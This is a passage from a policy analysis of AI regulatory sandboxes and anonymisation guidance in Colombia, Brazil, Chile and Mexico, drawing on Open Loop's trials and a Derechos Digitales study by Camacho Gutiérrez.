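The playbook was meant to help organisations choose a suitable technique for meeting the expectations of data protection law. This is hard because deleting names may not stop people from being identified. Suppose a clinic wants to share 10,000 patient records with a company that is developing a diagnostic tool. It deletes the names but keeps each patient's date of birth, sex and neighbourhood. With 20 neighbourhoods and 80 years of birth dates, there are more than a million possible combinations, so almost every patient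 would have a unique one. Anyone who knew those three facts about a patient could find their record.

If the clinic replaces dates of birth with ten-year age bands, only 320 combinations remain, with about 31 patients in each on average. This makes the records safer but less useful for studying a disease that depends on exact age. The clinic could also generate artificial records with similar statistics, or let the company train its model on the clinic's own computers so that the records never leave. Each option has different drawbacks and protects against different risks.

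Open Loop gathered evidence through desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops. Its summaries do not list the obstacles participants met, but the recommendations suggest what they were. Organisations seem to have been unsure when data counts as anonymous and whether the law allows them to process personal data to anonymise it. They also lacked a shared understanding of PETs, and small organisations lacked tools they could use without much adaptation.

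On the first point, Open Loop recommends a flexible test based on who might realistically get the data and whether they could identify anyone. Under such a test, age bands might be enough if the clinic shares the records only with a company bound by contract, but might not be if it publishes them online, where anyone can compare them with other sources. The approach is sensible, but it relies on an organisation to estimate the risk of identification honestly when it would often benefit from a low estimate.

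Open Loop also wants policymakers to state clearly that organisations may process data to make people harder to identify. Removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data, so a cautious lawyer might otherwise ask for fresh consent from every patient. The remaining recommendations are to hold discussions among the groups involved, fund open-source PETs for smaller organisations, and explore all these topics in regulatory sandboxes.

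Meta holds vast amounts of personal data and would benefit from flexible rules on anonymisation, so the conflict of interest in the Mexican trial arises here too.

The summaries for the two countries give the same five recommendations, although Open Loop presents the Uruguayan ones as suited to "Uruguay's unique context". The recommendations may match because the 19 organisations had the same problems, which would make the findings more convincing. But the trials also shared a sponsor, a subject and a method, which could have led to the same advice whatever the participants reported.

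Neither summary mentions a rule that changed afterwards. Brazil's regulator later set up a sandbox, as Open Loop had recommended, but it was already consulting the public on one in 2023, before the Brazilian report came out in April 2024.

### Colombia's sandbox for AI projects

Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), opened the first documented public sandbox for AI in Latin America in 2021. It had published a draft of the terms in November 2020, received 77 comments from 17 contributors, and replied to them in February 2021.

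The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce's *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021) sets out the final terms. Privacy by design means building data protection into a product from the start, and privacy by default means that its standard settings intrude as little as possible. Colombian companies, foreign companies and public bodies could apply. Their projects had to involve personal data and concern e-commerce, advertising or marketing. The projects also had to be at the design stage, before any processing of personal data had begun.

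Participants received no exemption from data protection law. The SIC offered them free, non-binding advice for at least a year, for example on how to assess a project's effects on privacy. It also said that if it later investigated participants, it would consider whether they had met its accountability standards. Colombian rules already required the SIC to take a company's data protection measures into account when setting penalties, so the sandbox mainly helped participants earn credit that any company could earn.

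Few projects entered the sandbox. Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a study for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, counted two in 2021, one in 2022 and none in 2023. The first two were a credit model for small digital loans and a chatbot for the city government of Barranquilla. The third was a system to prevent online impersonation.

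The credit model resembles the one used by the invented lender in earlier sections, but the SIC could not have observed its effects on real applicants. If a sandbox ends before a company processes any personal data, the regulator can spot problems in the plan, such as collecting more phone records than the model needs, but cannot learn how many people the model wrongly refuses or whether they understand the reasons.

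Camacho Gutiérrez found no published results from either round and concluded that the SIC had apparently dropped the scheme. The study, published in August 2025, stopped collecting data in December 2023, so it could have missed later publications. The SIC put each participant's responsibilities in a written agreement that the public could not see. Even so, the concept papers for the Brazilian and Chilean sandboxes cite Colombia as a success.

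In 2024 Colombia's SIC published External Circular 002, its first official guidelines on data protection and AI, which reinforce privacy by design. The sandbox covered the same subject and may well have contributed to the guidelines. But without a report on the three projects, nobody outside the SIC can tell which parts of the circular came from them, or whether the SIC would have written much the same text anyway.

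Camacho Gutiérrez offers two possible reasons for the lack of applicants and the loss of momentum. The authority may have struggled to keep a policy going when its leadership changed, and companies may have been drawn to a more generous scheme. In December 2021 the government issued Decree 1732, which lets regulators in any sector run sandboxes where companies test products without immediately facing all the usual legal consequences. The decree does not let regulators waive fundamental rights, which in Colombia include data protection, so a company whose project raised few data protection questions might have preferred to wait for a sandbox under the decree.

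### Brazil and Chile

Brazil's sandbox has a more specific aim, which is to help the ANPD find out what the transparency requirements for automated decisions in Article 20 of the country's data protection law can mean for generative AI. This makes it the closest official counterpart to the Mexican Open Loop trial, although in Brazil a regulator is in charge and the rule is already law.

In its 2023 consultation, the ANPD proposed admitting projects that use machine learning and generative AI, and asked whether to include public bodies as well as companies. It said it might lower some requirements during the tests, though this might not be necessary, and that any relief should leave the underlying rules in place. It also asked how to stop participants from compromising the rights of the people whose data they use.

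The ANPD issued its call for applications on 27 June 2025 and selected three companies on 14 October: Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported this selection as the sandbox's "final results". Because these are not test results, they do not yet show what Article 20 should require of a company or whether the ANPD should change its rules.

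Brazil's plans for recording what it learns are much better than Colombia's. The ANPD proposed indicators for judging participants' performance and promised to publish its lessons as guidelines. It also proposed a committee of experts from universities, industry and civil society to advise on the sandbox's design, operation and evaluation. If the ANPD follows these plans, outsiders will be able to check whether three companies gave it enough evidence to justify any change it makes.

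Chile had only proposals when Camacho Gutiérrez studied it. A 2021 concept paper describes a sandbox in which authorities could relax rules and learn lessons for future laws, but the public consultation on it had stayed open indefinitely. The government's AI bill of May 2024 also provides for sandboxes. Participants would have to pay for any harm they caused others, but would avoid administrative fines under the bill if they followed the authority's instructions in good faith. This exemption is a real incentive, which the SIC's scheme lacked. It would also make the quality of the authority's advice very important, because a company that followed bad advice would escape the fine.

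### What regulators have learned

Camacho Gutiérrez compared seven Latin American countries with Norway, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. Of the seven, only Colombia had run an AI sandbox by the end of 2023. Argentina and the Dominican Republic had mentioned sandboxes in their national AI strategies without working out who would run them or which rules they would test.

Camacho Gutiérrez argues that the idea spread largely through international organisations. The OECD recommends controlled experiments in its AI principles, and CAF, a Latin American development bank, helped write concept papers for Colombia, Brazil and Chile. Camacho Gutiérrez doubts that the EU was the main influence, because sandboxes were under discussion in Latin America before the EU published its first draft of the AI Act. This partly answers the worry that the region simply copies the EU, though a development bank's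 model can fit local institutions just as badly.

Supporters of these schemes now tend to stress learning over innovation. Learning is central to the plans for AI sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand. This is reasonable, because a regulator can design a sandbox to teach its staff but has no known way to make a few companies innovate. Learning is also a convenient goal, since almost any project will teach a regulator something.

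By 2025, none of the six schemes was known to have produced a final report, and none had compared different versions of a rule, as a proper experiment would. Brazil could do this by asking one group of companies to give the main reasons for a decision and another to say what would have changed it, and checking which explanations people understood better. But with only three companies, it could not easily separate the effect of the rule from differences between the companies.

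SIC staff who spent a year with a lender's engineers presumably understood credit models better afterwards, but without a published account, other regulators cannot use that knowledge, and it is lost when the staff leave. Norway's authority publishes an exit report on each project, but Camacho Gutiérrez still criticises the Norwegian scheme for not documenting its effects on regulation.

The small numbers may also reflect a shortage of specialist staff. Regulators could reach more companies with written guidance or an advice desk. Camacho Gutiérrez asks what a sandbox adds if it offers only advice, which regulators can usually give under their ordinary powers. The best answer is that working closely on a real project raises questions a regulator would not think of when writing guidance alone. Colombia could have supported that answer by publishing the questions its three projects raised.

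### Rights and public participation

The study's main criticism is that governments adopted sandboxes without examining their effects on human rights. Sandbox organisers often fail to obtain informed consent from the people companies test products on, according to legal research that Camacho Gutiérrez cites. A borrower might not know that an experimental model had scored their application, and so would have no reason to question the result.

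Colombia avoided this problem by admitting only projects that had not yet handled personal data, but as a result it learned nothing about effects on people. Decree 1732 instead allows tests on real customers, makes participants liable for damage and forbids any relaxation of fundamental rights. Camacho Gutiérrez objects that it is unclear who would check that a sandbox stays within those limits.

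Katerina Yordanova, whom the study quotes, argues that strong guarantees of rights make a sandbox less attractive, because companies join mainly to escape some legal restrictions. The SIC's sandbox had no participants in its third year, which is consistent with her argument but is weak evidence for it, since the sandbox also excluded most kinds of AI project. Norway's sandbox suggests a partial solution. The Norwegian authority granted no exemptions but said it did not intend to take corrective action against participants during the project, and the sandbox attracted enough of them to run for several years.

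A regulator that has advised a company may also hesitate to punish it later. The SIC stated that the sandbox did not suspend any of its legal duties, and Britain's AI advice service tells companies that regulators can still take enforcement action. These statements preserve the regulators' formal powers, but it is harder to know whether officials would use them against a project they had helped to design. The Colombian record contains no such case.

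The SIC's sandbox was open to foreign companies, but Latin American authorities often struggle to enforce orders against companies based in Silicon Valley. The study recommends that foreign companies accept local jurisdiction and appoint a local representative before they enter a sandbox. This seems a modest requirement in return for free advice from a regulator.

The public has mostly participated by commenting on the rules before a sandbox opens. Decree 1732 requires at least 15 days of consultation on each proposed sandbox. Brazil's expert committee would go further, because its members could also help evaluate the outcome. Neither arrangement guarantees a role for the people a system makes decisions about.

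### Mexico's bills and the sandbox on the OECD's list

Mexico has discussed sandboxes for years. Its 2018 AI strategy proposed a "data sandbox", a secure place for researchers and companies to share data. The proposal did not involve a regulator testing products or rules.

Senators have since introduced several AI bills, but Mexico still had no general AI law in mid-2026. In December 2025, Guerra, a Green Party senator, proposed a general law for the public and private sectors, *Ley General Para El Uso Y Control De La Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra, 2025), and called it paradoxical that Mexico had used AI for six years without regulating it. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz, 2026), a bill from the governing party, Morena, followed in February. Its preamble lists regulatory sandboxes among the measures in other countries' AI strategies. A preamble has no legal force, so a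 Mexican sandbox would need an article that names a responsible authority and sets out its powers.

The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies has an entry called *Sandbox Regulatorio Mexico*. The catalogue includes reports, guides and proposals as well as working schemes, so a listing does not mean that companies can apply to a sandbox. The entry probably refers to a British Embassy project, in which the embassy held round tables with Mexican legislators and regulators and used British government money to pay for a report.

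The British embassy published a document whose title translates as "Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Mexico: Towards a National Strategy and the Relevance of the Sandbox". In it, the embassy proposed a national AI agency and a strategy closely tied to the government's digital strategy, according to Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México*. There is no sign that a regulator has admitted a company to a sandbox or begun a test.

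Sissi de la Peña and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024 for the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), a Senate-backed group of companies, academics and others. They wanted a sandbox to test whether the AI law and its system of governance worked. Mexico has not passed such a law, so for now a sandbox there, like Colombia's, could test only how existing rules (such as those on personal data) apply to AI. Testing draft clauses from the Senate bills would require a policy prototype.

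During ANIA's discussions in 2023, de la Peña asked whether Mexico should experiment with AI when it had not managed to use the sandboxes that its financial technology law already allowed. Camacho Gutiérrez says this was the only case in the study where a country's advocates had looked critically at their earlier experience.
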